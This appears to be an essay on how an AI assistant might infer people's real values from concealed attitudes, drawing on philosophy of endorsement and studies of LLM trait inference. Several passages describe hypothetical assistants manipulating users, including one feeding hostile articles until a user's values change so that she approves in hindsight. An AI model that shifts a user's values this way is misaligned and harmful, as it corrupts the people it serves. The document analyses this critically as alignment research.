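Armstrong and Mindermann suggest one kind of evidence that goes beyond behaviour. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as though he has it. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

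If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she called because her estimated chance of winning was high or because it was low, provided the label "chance of winning" meant what it seems to mean. With a human, one would have to interpret brain activity, which has no labels. Even a perfect reading would only show how much of Ruth's rating comes from attraction to the website and how much from disapproval of it. It would not show which of the two should count.

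#### Corrections that make themselves true

A system acts on its estimate, and its actions can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they love the products. An assistant that estimated 7 for Ruth would send her more hostile articles. If she gave in and read them, the record would seem to confirm the estimate.

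Their framework can describe this as interference. Under its definition, a system overrides a person's wants when it puts them in situations where their behaviour serves those wants badly. But the system can only recognise that it is doing this if it has already identified Ruth's wants correctly. If it has identified them wrongly, it will treat her resistance to the articles as the lapse. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system which models someone as irrational can expect to gain by taking decisions away from them. A correction for self-censorship gives the system a reason to do this, because it classifies part of the person's conduct as a distortion.

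### Detecting lies about values

Armstrong's 2018 post *Using lying to detect human values* proposed a way to supply the missing assumption. When people claim values they plainly lack, they often grimace or hesitate as they do when they lie about facts. Armstrong's explanation is that everyone has a model of their own values, and that contradicting it triggers the same reactions as contradicting a known fact. Researchers could therefore train an AI system to recognise lies about facts, where they can check the answers, then run it on people's statements about their values and disbelieve those that look like lies.

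With a perfect detector, this would correctly separate Daniel from Ruth, which the ratings could not do. Daniel will lie if asked whether 2 is his real opinion of the pension plan, while Ruth will say yes about her 2 for the website and mean it.

It would do so because Armstrong's proposal defines a person's values by their own model of them, and rests on the explicit normative assumption that lies about values resemble lies about facts. The proposal also requires lies about facts to leave a detectable trace, a requirement that can be tested.

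*Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) notes that people relying on intuition detect lies no better than chance. Automated detectors have done better on some collections of text, but they may have been picking up on something other than deception. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested many of them on arguments in which lying meant arguing against one's own belief, whether or not the individual statements were accurate. Detectors that had performed well elsewhere fell to near chance. Language models called most of the texts truthful, and their stated reasons show that they relied on whether the content was factually correct and whether it was phrased as a personal opinion.

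Both habits are bad for Armstrong's purpose. A detector trained on factual lies can score well by learning which statements are false, but "I disapprove of homosexuality" can't be checked against facts about the world. It is also phrased as a personal opinion, so these models would tend to classify it as honest. The experiments used only written text, and Armstrong had facial expressions and hesitation in mind, so video might work better. But Daniel has practiced hiding his reactions for years, and he may look most nervous when he finally tells someone the truth.

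Self-deception is a separate difficulty, which a commenter raised under the post. Many people who claim to be kind or to love animals, but act otherwise, believe what they say. *From Defense to Advocacy* (Wei, Carney and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from psychology between a person's façade, which is what they know about themselves and keep from others, and their blind spot, which is what others can tell about them and they cannot. Lie detection can reveal only the façade. If a manager sincerely believes that she welcomes criticism but sidelines everyone who offers it, a perfect lie detector would classify her statement as honest.

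Armstrong could reply that this is correct, because if her model of herself defines her values, she does value criticism and merely acts badly on it. That position is respectable, but it is a substantive claim about what values are, and her staff might dispute it.

The assumption has the same role in Ruth's case. She isn't lying when she says she wishes immigrants well, so the detector doesn't flag her statement and her hostility goes unrecorded. Anyone who thinks her hostility is the more honest part of her will say the method has missed it. If she denied ever feeling hostile, the detector might catch a lie, but the lie would be about whether the feeling exists. Omar's congratulations card is harder to classify. He may be both pleased for his friend and envious, in which case "I'm so happy for you" is true, incomplete and polite, and it isn't clear what a detector should report.

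### How well language models infer private traits

Language models can often infer things that people have not said. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 inferred from a Reddit post complaining about waiting for a "hook turn" that the writer was in Melbourne, which is known for that traffic manoeuvre. Inferring someone's attitudes works similarly, but the clues are weaker.

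Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages that explicitly stated demographic facts such as age, gender or religion. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, then inferred users' traits from the remaining messages. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of people labeled with a trait who have it) with recall (the share of people with the trait whom the model identified). The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. In a group of 212 Indian users, it scored 0.71 for religion and only 0.52 for how they had voted.

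The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to classify users who asked technical questions as male and users with contemporary interests as young, so it correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. More data would not correct such errors, because a woman who writes software would keep asking technical questions, and the model would treat each one as further evidence that she is a man.

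Political views may be easier to infer in the United States. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o posts on non-political subjects and asked whether each writer leaned Republican or Democratic. Guessing would score 0.5. Lee and colleagues reached 0.685 on the debating site Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit by combining the judgments in which the model reported the most confidence. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more about a writer's politics than posts about sport or films, and some apparently neutral words, such as "Tesla", also indicated political leaning.

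But everyone in that study had either stated their party or been active and well liked in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to reveal their politics. The sample would exclude the people a correction is meant for, such as a conservative who has learned to talk like his liberal colleagues.

Results for personality conflict. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews about people's recent experiences. The models' estimates correlated with the participants' own questionnaires at 0.27 at best, or about 7 per cent of the variation between people. This is close to the average of 0.29 that *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reported for older models and Facebook posts. But *Assessing personality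 using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used streams of thought and daily video diaries, and found agreement with questionnaires comparable to or better than established benchmarks, such as how well other people's ratings match a person's own. Averaging the scores from seven models worked best. The kind of text may explain part of the difference, since people speaking their thoughts aloud probably reveal more than people answering an interviewer's set questions.

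Zhu and colleagues also found that when they ran a model several times on the same transcript, it mostly gave nearly the same answer. An assistant that checked its estimate by repeating it would therefore become more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate.

The bigger problem here is that these personality studies score the model's estimate against what the participant reported. If someone exaggerated their conscientiousness on the questionnaire and the model correctly estimated their actual level, the study would count that as an error. High agreement could even mean that a model is good at reproducing how people like to present themselves.

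To measure how well a system detects concealment, researchers need people whose hidden traits they already know. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated such people in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They took 240 profiles from a national health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat about their mental health, with instructions to keep personal details private by default and to deflect when something felt too sensitive. Another model then read the conversations. It recovered between 33 and 41 per cent of each profile, and when it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

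Of these studies, that one comes closest to testing people who are holding something back, but Claude was imitating reticence. A model may leave clues that a frightened person has learned to remove, or omit clues that a real person would let slip. The facts were also things like medication and education, which have definite answers, rather than feelings that a person disowns.

Several of these studies used models well behind the best available at the end of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. Better inference would help most in judging whether Daniel is hiding something, but it would not affect the choice between 2 and 7.

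### What a positive result means for one person

When a trait is rare, even an accurate detector is usually wrong about the people it flags. Suppose 5 per cent of a firm's staff privately hold a view opposite to the one they profess. A detector finds 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). That would be better than most of the results above, but about two-thirds of the people it flagged would not hold the opposite view.

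Among 1,000 employees, 50 are concealing the opposite view, and the detector flags 45 of them. The other 950 are sincere, and it wrongly flags 95. So it flags 140 people, and 45 of the 140 are concealing anything:

P(concealing | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A flagged person has about a 32 per cent chance of hiding the opposite view. If the assistant corrected everyone it flagged, it would recover the real views of 45 people but wrongly reverse the stated views of 95 who had said what they meant.

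Published scores can hide this problem. The political study had almost equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so a detector that was right 80 per cent of the time about each side would also be right for about 80 per cent of the people it labelled Republican. If the same detector looked for a view held by 5 per cent of people, only 17 per cent of those it flagged would hold it. For 90 per cent of flagged people to hold the view at that base rate, a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5 per cent.

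A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise the 32 per cent to 81 per cent, but independent signals are hard to get. Running the same model again doesn't provide one, and two different models may well share the stereotype that technical people are men.

A system that serves one person can use the group rates from list experiments in place of a guessed base rate. If such a survey showed that 30 per cent of Daniel's firm privately disagreed with the policy they professed to support, a flag from the same detector would mean a 79 per cent chance that he was concealing disagreement. The assistant would be more confident about Daniel because of what his colleagues think, and equally confident about any sincere colleague it flagged by mistake.

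In the first example, the 45 people the system flagged correctly would all contradict their professed view in a secret ballot. But a detector that works from deleted drafts, late-night reading and lingering would also flag people like Ruth, who have a concealed inclination that they would vote against. If 15 of the 45 were like her, correcting everyone who was flagged would give the right value for 30 of the 140 people.

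## The view that a person's values are the desires they endorse

Ruth and Daniel both hide an attitude, but Daniel stands by his private opinion, whereas Ruth wishes her hostility would go away. Several philosophers think this difference determines what each of them values. They hold that some of a person's desires are truly the person's own and others merely occur in them, and that only the first kind show what the person values. If they are right, the rating that reflects Daniel's values is the 7 he gives the pension plan anonymously, and the one that reflects Ruth's is the 2 she gives the hostile website in company.

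### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as Ruth's desire to read a hostile article. Ruth's wish to be rid of her hostility is a second-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act. Ruth may want to read the article and also want to close the page, and whichever desire she acts on is her will at that moment.

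A second-order desire doesn't always put a person on one side of a conflict. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug, so that he can understand them better. He wants the craving, but he doesn't want it to make him take the drug. A second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be one's will, matters more. Ruth has one, because she wants to act on her desire to close the page.

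Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Animals and small children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too.

Three drug addicts, all with the same irresistible craving, illustrate the theory. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. By siding with his desire to abstain, he makes that desire "more truly his own", and he can sensibly complain that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may also feel torn between desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. All three take the drug, so a system that learned only from their choices would infer that they want the same thing.

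Ruth is a mild case of the unwilling addict. When she lingers over the article, she acts on a desire she has rejected.

Daniel's professed disapproval is not a desire he endorses, since he doesn't disapprove. But he wants to keep his job, and he wants that desire to govern what he says at work. He therefore endorses hiding his opinion without endorsing the one he professes. An assistant that worked out his real view and revealed it would serve one thing he endorses by frustrating another, his desire to keep that view hidden.

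Omar doesn't want anyone to discuss his envy, but he may have no second-order volition about the envy itself. In that case, according to Frankfurt's 1971 theory, he neither endorses nor rejects it.

Frankfurt's later *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005) gives a different answer. It describes identification, the relation by which people take a desire as their own, as normal. People accept most of what they find in themselves without noticing, some of it gladly and some of it in "weary resignation", and either kind of acceptance is enough to make a desire their own. Omar's envy is therefore his if he has resigned himself to it, but not if he pushes it away whenever it comes, and his silence is compatible with either.

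Frankfurt is also stricter here about desires that people reject. He imagines a father who suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real and may reveal something about the father's unconscious mind, but it gives him no reason to kill his son, and it would be absurd to tell him that he has a weak one outweighed by stronger reasons. By the same argument, Ruth's hostility should count for nothing in deciding what to show her. An assistant that averaged her ratings and settled on 4.5 would be giving that hostility half the weight.

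Frankfurt was writing about freedom and what makes someone a person, not offering a theory of values. He allowed that second-order volitions can be capricious. Sayre-McCord and Smith say in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that he later argued that the idea of a desire of one's own cannot explain what it is to value something. Others have connected endorsed desires with values, but anyone who cites Frankfurt for the claim that endorsed desires are values goes further than he did.

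### Why a higher-order desire should have authority

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order volition should have any special standing, since it is itself a desire. If Ruth wants to read the article and also wants that desire not to move her to act, she has two competing desires and might not care which prevails. She could even be a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire would only add another competing desire.

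Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go up another level. Frankfurt later admitted that "decisive commitment" had been "terribly obscure" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*).

His next attempt treated identification as a decision to embrace one desire and reject its rival. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that he didn't analyse what such a decision consists of. He also appealed to wholeheartedness, which means having no reservations about the side one has taken. This stops the regress when a person is satisfied with their higher-order desire and has no further desire to be rid of it. But as Sayre-McCord and Smith explain, many critics found this insufficient, because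 a desire can be unopposed and still be arbitrary.

Some philosophers also doubt that people should aim to be wholehearted. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues from cases in which mixed desires contribute to a person's wellbeing. Omar may be a better friend for being both pleased and envious than if he had talked himself into feeling only one of them. An assistant built to resolve his ambivalence would need some reason to think it made him worse off.

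Watson's proposal starts from the difference between desiring a thing and thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say make up a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves.

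This explains why Ruth's second-order desire has authority. Because she thinks immigrants deserve goodwill, she wants her hostility not to determine how she acts. Watson observes that people deciding what to do usually start by asking which action is worth doing, rather than which of their desires to act on.

A designer would have to be careful with this definition, however. Daniel is cool when he tells his manager that he disapproves of homosexuality, and he is deceiving his manager, not himself. Taken literally, a test based on what people articulate in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment could count the disapproval as his value. Watson obviously means sincere statements, but a system can't assume that a statement is sincere.

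Ruth's case raises a problem that Watson himself discusses. Some desires temporarily affect a person's judgment, so that what they want seems worthwhile only while they want it. Late at night, Ruth may think the hostile article makes some fair points, and the next morning be embarrassed that she thought so. Watson would rely on her morning judgment. That seems right for Ruth, but a system then has to know which of her judgments she made under the influence of the desire.

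His account also distinguishes two parts of Omar's envy. Watson notes that most emotions, unlike simple appetites, involve beliefs and some sort of valuation. Omar's envy probably includes the thought that his friend's job is worth having, and he may stand by that on reflection, but he may see nothing good in wanting his friend to fail. An assistant that treated the envy as a single preference would miss the difference between helping Omar look for a better job and helping him resent his friend.

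#### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman traces this authority to a person's plans. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his view, a desire is a person's own when she has a higher-order intention or policy of treating it as providing a reason for action. Such policies have authority because they organise her life over time. Ruth, for example, may have a policy of not treating her hostility as a reason when she decides how to vote, what to read or whom to hire. She can lapse for an evening and still have that policy.

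Daniel gives his professed disapproval no weight when he decides where to live or whom to love. He has a policy of talking as if he disapproved, but he has it because of his job. Bratman's theory may give an answer about Omar where the other theories don't. Omar can have a policy of not letting his envy determine how he treats his friend even if he hasn't reached a verdict on the envy itself, and the congratulations card would fit such a policy.

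Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that a policy can make a desire someone's own without a judgment behind it. If someone has a policy of treating a desire as a reason but believes that it isn't one, the policy seems a poor ground for calling the desire theirs. But if having the policy requires believing that the desire gives them a reason, Bratman's view becomes close to Watson's. Daniel is a good test because he has some long-standing policies about what to say that he learned out of fear. They count as his in Bratman's sense only if he treats the desires behind them as reasons.

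Their more general complaint is that these theories confuse the desires a person has made their own with the desires they ought to have in order to be free. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to act on her desire to drink, yet the desire may be so central to her life that she could not honestly disown it. They propose that a desire or belief is someone's own, in one important sense, if it is stable enough to be characteristic of them, whether or not they like it. T. M. Scanlon similarly mentions the possibility that a desire can be truly part of us because of its role in our lives, even though we never freely adopted it.

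Sayre-McCord and Smith accept that endorsement may still capture what a person willingly accepts as their own. An assistant can use both ideas. If Ruth's hostility has lasted for twenty years, the assistant needs to know that to predict what she will click on, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should help her click on it.

### Endorsing a desire and avowing it

In these theories, endorsement is a relation between a person and their own desires, and it need not involve an audience. Telling others about it is a separate act, which people perform for many reasons. So although the theories favour the better side that Ruth presents to others, they don't imply that a system should believe what people present.

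Daniel expresses disapproval that he doesn't endorse and keeps his real opinion to himself, though he endorses it. Ruth both expresses and endorses her goodwill. An alcoholic who admits at a support meeting that he wants a drink is expressing a desire he rejects. So the theories favour self-presentation only when it matches what the person privately endorses, as Ruth's does.

People's statements about their second-order desires are evidence of what they endorse, but the pressure that distorts their ordinary statements distorts these too. Suppose the assistant on Daniel's work account asks whether he wishes he felt differently about homosexuality. He has the same reason to say no as he had to profess disapproval. Ruth may say that she hates her hostile feelings, but a bigot who is content with such feelings might say the same in polite company. Asking about second-order desires therefore doesn't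 show whether a gap between public and private ratings comes from censorship or temptation. The theories specify what would make one explanation right, but someone still has to find out which explanation fits the person giving the ratings.

Removing the audience wouldn't fully solve this because, as Frankfurt acknowledged, people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as well as their first-order ones.

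### When pressure produces the endorsement

The hardest case for these theories is someone who sincerely rejects the desire he hides. Samuel, another invented person, is gay and grew up in a congregation that taught him homosexuality is a grave wrong. He still believes this, though he now lives in a city where nobody would punish him for being gay. He tells nobody that he is attracted to men, and he wishes the attraction would stop.

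Samuel's case has the same structure as Ruth's. He has a concealed inclination, he sincerely rejects it, and he endorses the attitude he presents. His disapproval counts as his own under both Frankfurt's theory and Watson's, and his attraction counts as something he finds in himself. Most people who accept that result for Ruth will hesitate to accept it for Samuel, because the pressure that makes Daniel lie seems to have made Samuel believe the lie.

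This wouldn't persuade Frankfurt. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. He holds that what counts is a person's present effort to define and manage themselves, "not the story of how we came to be" in our situation. He had already allowed in 1971 that the willing addict could be fully responsible for taking the drug even if someone else had deliberately addicted him. But these are claims about responsibility, and one can hold Samuel responsible for acting on his convictions and still wonder whether an assistant should treat them as settling what he values.

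Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, discussed in Faraci and Shoemaker's *Good Selves, True Selves*, raises the same worry. JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, grows up embracing his father's values and tortures a peasant on a whim. Wolf thought his upbringing meant he wasn't responsible. But when Faraci and Shoemaker asked people to rate his blameworthiness from 1 to 7, the average was around 5, compared with around 6 for a torturer without that childhood. People apparently thought the upbringing reduced his blame but still attributed the cruelty to him. Ratings of blame are indirect evidence about values, though, and JoJo has no suppressed inclination that might count as his real values instead.

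Watson describes a similar case that his theory can handle. Someone learned as a child that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it as an adult, although he sees no justification for continuing his own marriage. That aversion isn't one of his values, because it comes only from his upbringing and no longer reflects his judgment. If Samuel had stopped believing the doctrine but still felt guilty, Watson could treat the guilt the same way. But Samuel does believe the doctrine. His upbringing has shaped the judgment itself, and Watson's test doesn't cover how a judgment was formed.

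#### Looking at the history

Gerald Dworkin replied by adding a condition he called procedural independence. A person's identification with a desire gives it authority only if the identification did not result from manipulation, deception, coercive persuasion or other influences that undermine the ability to reflect. In 1991, John Christman made the history of the desire itself central. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. The person must also be minimally rational and not self-deceived, and nothing may inhibit their reflection.

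Both conditions work well for influences that depend on secrecy. If someone hypnotised Ruth into hating immigrants and being glad of it, she would endorse her hostility, but she would probably object once she learned how she got it.

Samuel already knows how he came by his convictions, and he may be grateful for the sermons and lessons when he looks back on them. On a simple reading of Christman's test, he wouldn't have resisted their influence, so his disapproval passes the test. One could reply that he is grateful because the congregation inhibited his ability to reflect. That may be true, especially if it lied to him about gay people or threatened to cut him off from his family for asking questions. But if his teachers were kind, sincere and open to argument, the reply begins to look like an objection to his conclusion itself.

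The question of what Samuel would have thought if he had grown up under no influence has no answer either. Every child learns to evaluate things from other people, so a Samuel without any upbringing would have no standpoint from which to judge. A Samuel with a liberal upbringing would probably judge differently, but that upbringing would explain his judgment just as the religious one explains his actual judgment.

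Social pressure may have shaped Ruth's goodwill too. Perhaps her school punished racist remarks and her parents were ashamed of an uncle who made them. If social pressure were enough to discredit an endorsement, it would discredit hers as well as Samuel's. Defenders of a historical test have to distinguish education from indoctrination by the methods used, regardless of whether they like the result. They can do this in clear cases, such as threats and concealed facts, but much ordinary moral upbringing is harder to classify because it combines reasons with the fear of disapproval.

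Even when an endorsement fails the test, that doesn't establish what the person values instead. If the congregation did lie to Samuel and threaten him, his disapproval of his attraction has less authority, but this doesn't by itself make the attraction an endorsed value. Nomy Arpaly's objections to endorsement theories, or the idea that social pressure can invert people's preferences, might support counting the attraction as a value, but that would be a separate argument. A system that relied only on Dworkin and Christman would have to remain uncertain about Samuel's values, and it would rarely have enough information about his childhood to apply their tests.

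### Endorsement in alignment research

Researchers who study how AI systems change people discuss these ideas under the name "meta-preferences". Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the term for preferences about what one's preferences are or will be. They cite Frankfurt, and their example of people who can have racist instincts they want not to have closely resembles Ruth's case. Their definition of a preference includes automatic likes and dislikes, so Ruth's flashes of hostility count as preferences and her rejection of them as a meta-preference.

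This makes their view less severe than Frankfurt's. They warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. Someone who loves pop music and vaguely wishes they liked opera would be badly served by a playlist full of opera. Frankfurt could say that this person hasn't outlawed pop, but a system would still need to tell a vague wish from a firm rejection. How hard Ruth tries to stop reading hostile articles would be evidence of which one she has.

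Franklin and colleagues also question the idea of serving the preferences people would have if they were informed, calm and free of pressure. Those conditions are themselves meta-preferences, and not everyone shares them. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. A designer who always relies on what users prefer when calm has therefore adopted Watson's view on behalf of every user.

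They add a category, preference-change preferences, which concern how one's preferences form. Someone may be happy to come to like exercise, but not through subliminal messages. This resembles Dworkin's condition, except that it depends on what the person thinks of a method of influence, not only on the philosopher's list of bad ones. Using these preferences protects people best against future changes. Samuel could tell an assistant which methods he would accept from now on, but his upbringing would have shaped his answer.

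#### Judging from the end of the process

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) turns endorsement into a formal constraint. It models a person's preferences as a state, θ<sub>t</sub>, that changes over time, partly because of the system's own actions. The state has layers, from short-term wants through goals and identity to abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, while staying within five constraints. Kanwal and Tran also call these constraints meta-preferences, but they use the term differently from the 2022 paper, where a meta-preference belongs to a particular person, such as Ruth. They propose the same constraints for everyone and acknowledge that other choices are possible.

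The constraint that they call reflective endorsement is

J<sub>refl</sub>(τ) = D<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>refl</sub>

Here τ is the whole course of events, including what the system did and how the person changed. T is the final moment, and θ<sub>T</sub> is the person's preference state at that moment. D<sub>refl</sub> measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back from that state, and it is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The constraint requires D<sub>refl</sub> to stay within a tolerance, ε<sub>refl</sub>.

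Judging in hindsight makes sense for many decisions. A student may resent a difficult course in October and be grateful for it in June. But the system can also satisfy the constraint by changing the person who looks back. Suppose Ruth's goodwill towards immigrants starts at 8 out of 10. One assistant gives her balanced news for a year. Her goodwill stays at 8, she regrets a few evenings with hostile articles, and her dissatisfaction is 1. Another assistant feeds her hostile articles until her goodwill falls to 2. This would have horrified her at the start, but she is now pleased with the change, so her dissatisfaction is 0. With a tolerance of 2, both assistants pass, and the one that corrupted her gets the better score.

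A related constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran intend it to bring everyday choices into line with deeper commitments. But some of the measures they suggest are symmetric, so the distance between two layers is the same in either direction. By these measures, Ruth's conflict would shrink just as much if her values sank to the level of her impulses as if her impulses improved.

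Kanwal and Tran recognise the danger of manipulation, and their main protection against it is a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy:

Δ<sub>θ</sub>(t) = d(E<sub>system</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>baseline</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>])

The function d measures the distance between the two. This distance must stay below one limit at every moment, and its sum over time must stay below another. Suppose Ruth's goodwill would have stayed at 8 without the assistant, and the limit at any moment is 1 point. The assistant that lowered it to 2 fails, because the difference is 6 points.

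The protection depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose that without the assistant, Ruth would have used a news feed that moved her from 8 to 5 over the year. If that is the baseline, an assistant that also moves her to 5 has no measured influence, while one that helps her stay at 8, as she wanted, has moved her 3 points and breaks the limit. For Samuel, a baseline of leaving him alone preserves whatever the congregation did to him. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing path reflects harms such as discrimination, and that intervention may then be necessary. Someone has to decide which paths those are, because, as they acknowledge, their framework doesn't determine this.

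Asking both the earlier and the later person to approve would stop the assistant from corrupting Ruth, but it could also block changes that people are later rightly glad of. Kanwal and Tran discuss a related but strict rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference state in the model. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that follows the rule might often do nothing.

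The framework would let an assistant help correct any factual errors behind Samuel's disapproval without deciding which side of him is right. Under another of its constraints, a system must not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences, but may help correct them where the evidence is reliable. If Samuel disapproves partly because he falsely believes that gay couples never stay together, the assistant could show him the evidence. The constraint does not cover moral disagreement, so if he accepts the evidence and still thinks homosexuality is wrong, it does not authorize the assistant to keep trying to change his mind.

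## The view that concealed inclinations can be a person's values

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel guilty. He grew up in a slave state and has never questioned slavery, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done Huck no harm. He decides to report Jim, feels relieved, and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had. Two men hunting runaways then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white.

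Huck thinks he did wrong, out of weakness, by not betraying Jim. Like Samuel, he sincerely accepts what his community taught him and hides an inclination that goes against it. In Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires, Huck's loyalty to Jim would be a desire he rejects, and so not truly his own. Most readers think this loyalty is the best thing about him. If the readers are right, a person's values can't depend only on what that person endorses.

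### Sympathy against a bad morality

Philosophers took up the case after Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, described it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to bring someone misfortune, rather than a judgment about what one ought to do. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Miss Watson has done nothing to deserve her loss, and Jim even plans to steal his own children if he can't buy them. When Jim praises him for keeping his promise, Huck just feels sick. An assistant that asked Huck for his reasons would therefore hear only reasons to betray Jim.

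Bennett thinks people should use their sympathies to test their principles, and should rely on principles when their sympathy fails. But he doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque" or conclude that feelings reveal what a person really values. When a sick child screams and clings to his mother as the doctor comes, for example, it could be wrong for her to give in to her sympathy. The poet Wilfred Owen went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw and felt made him almost a pacifist. Huck never considers changing his principles in this way. He assumes that the morality he learned is the only one, so when he can't live by it he gives up on morality altogether.

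Samuel could revise his doctrine in light of his feelings, which Huck did not do. If Samuel fell in love with a man and could no longer believe that the relationship was a grave wrong, Bennett would count that as a good reason to revise the doctrine. But until Samuel revises it, Bennett's argument gives no reason to count the attraction, rather than the doctrine, as his value. The argument doesn't support Ruth's hostility, because hostility isn't a form of sympathy. If she tested her principles against her feelings for immigrants she knows, those feelings would probably support her goodwill.

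People's accounts of such inner conflicts can also be part of their self-presentation. Another of Bennett's examples is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps and told SS generals that they had carried out mass murder and remained decent. Bennett infers that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims, overrode it on principle and suffered stomach trouble as a result. Holton disagrees in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*. Earlier in the same speech, Himmler said that decency was owed only to people of German blood, and he already had the stomach pains in 1928, long before the killings. Holton finds no evidence that he ever felt sympathy for the people he persecuted. If he felt none, anyone who takes the speech as a sign of a troubled conscience has accepted Himmler's flattering account of himself.

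### Doing right for reasons one cannot state

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, give Huck more credit than Bennett does. Akrasia means acting against one's own judgment of what is best, as when someone decides to stop after two drinks and has a fourth. Arpaly and Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because his judgment was wrong and what he did instead was right. They think he was responding, without knowing it, to the moral reasons for protecting Jim, and would have acted differently if those reasons had been different.

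In *Unprincipled virtue*, Arpaly (2003) develops this into an account of moral worth, in which people deserve credit for responding to whatever makes an action right, even if their conscious principles condemn the action. Another of her examples is a young fan of the novelist Ayn Rand who believes that selfishness is right but isn't selfish herself. An assistant that followed the fan's philosophy would help her neglect her friends. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a more general view that draws support from such cases. On this view, people's true values are theirs whether or not they endorse them or even know about them.

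Holton doubts that Huck is such a case. In a version of the episode that Twain prepared for a reading tour in 1895, Huck says he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck can't tell what is right, he isn't acting against his judgment, because he hasn't reached one. Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. Holton answers that an invented case can teach us about moral motivation only if real people could be like that. He finds it hard to believe that someone could consistently treat a friend as an equal, know that he was doing so, and see nothing good in it. People do deceive themselves about morality, but usually to make themselves look better, and Huck would be making himself look worse.

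Twain's own childhood fits Holton's reading. When Twain was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. Twain believed the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed to him "somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why.

Holton allows that a person may be good unwittingly. The philosopher Zoë Johnson King argued that a person who has no idea she is doing something does it only by accident, and that nobody earns credit for an accident. Holton's counterexample is riding a bicycle. To turn, a cyclist first steers briefly in the opposite direction, which makes the bicycle lean. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they do it reliably, not by accident. Huck differs from these cyclists because he notices what he is doing and has time to think about it.

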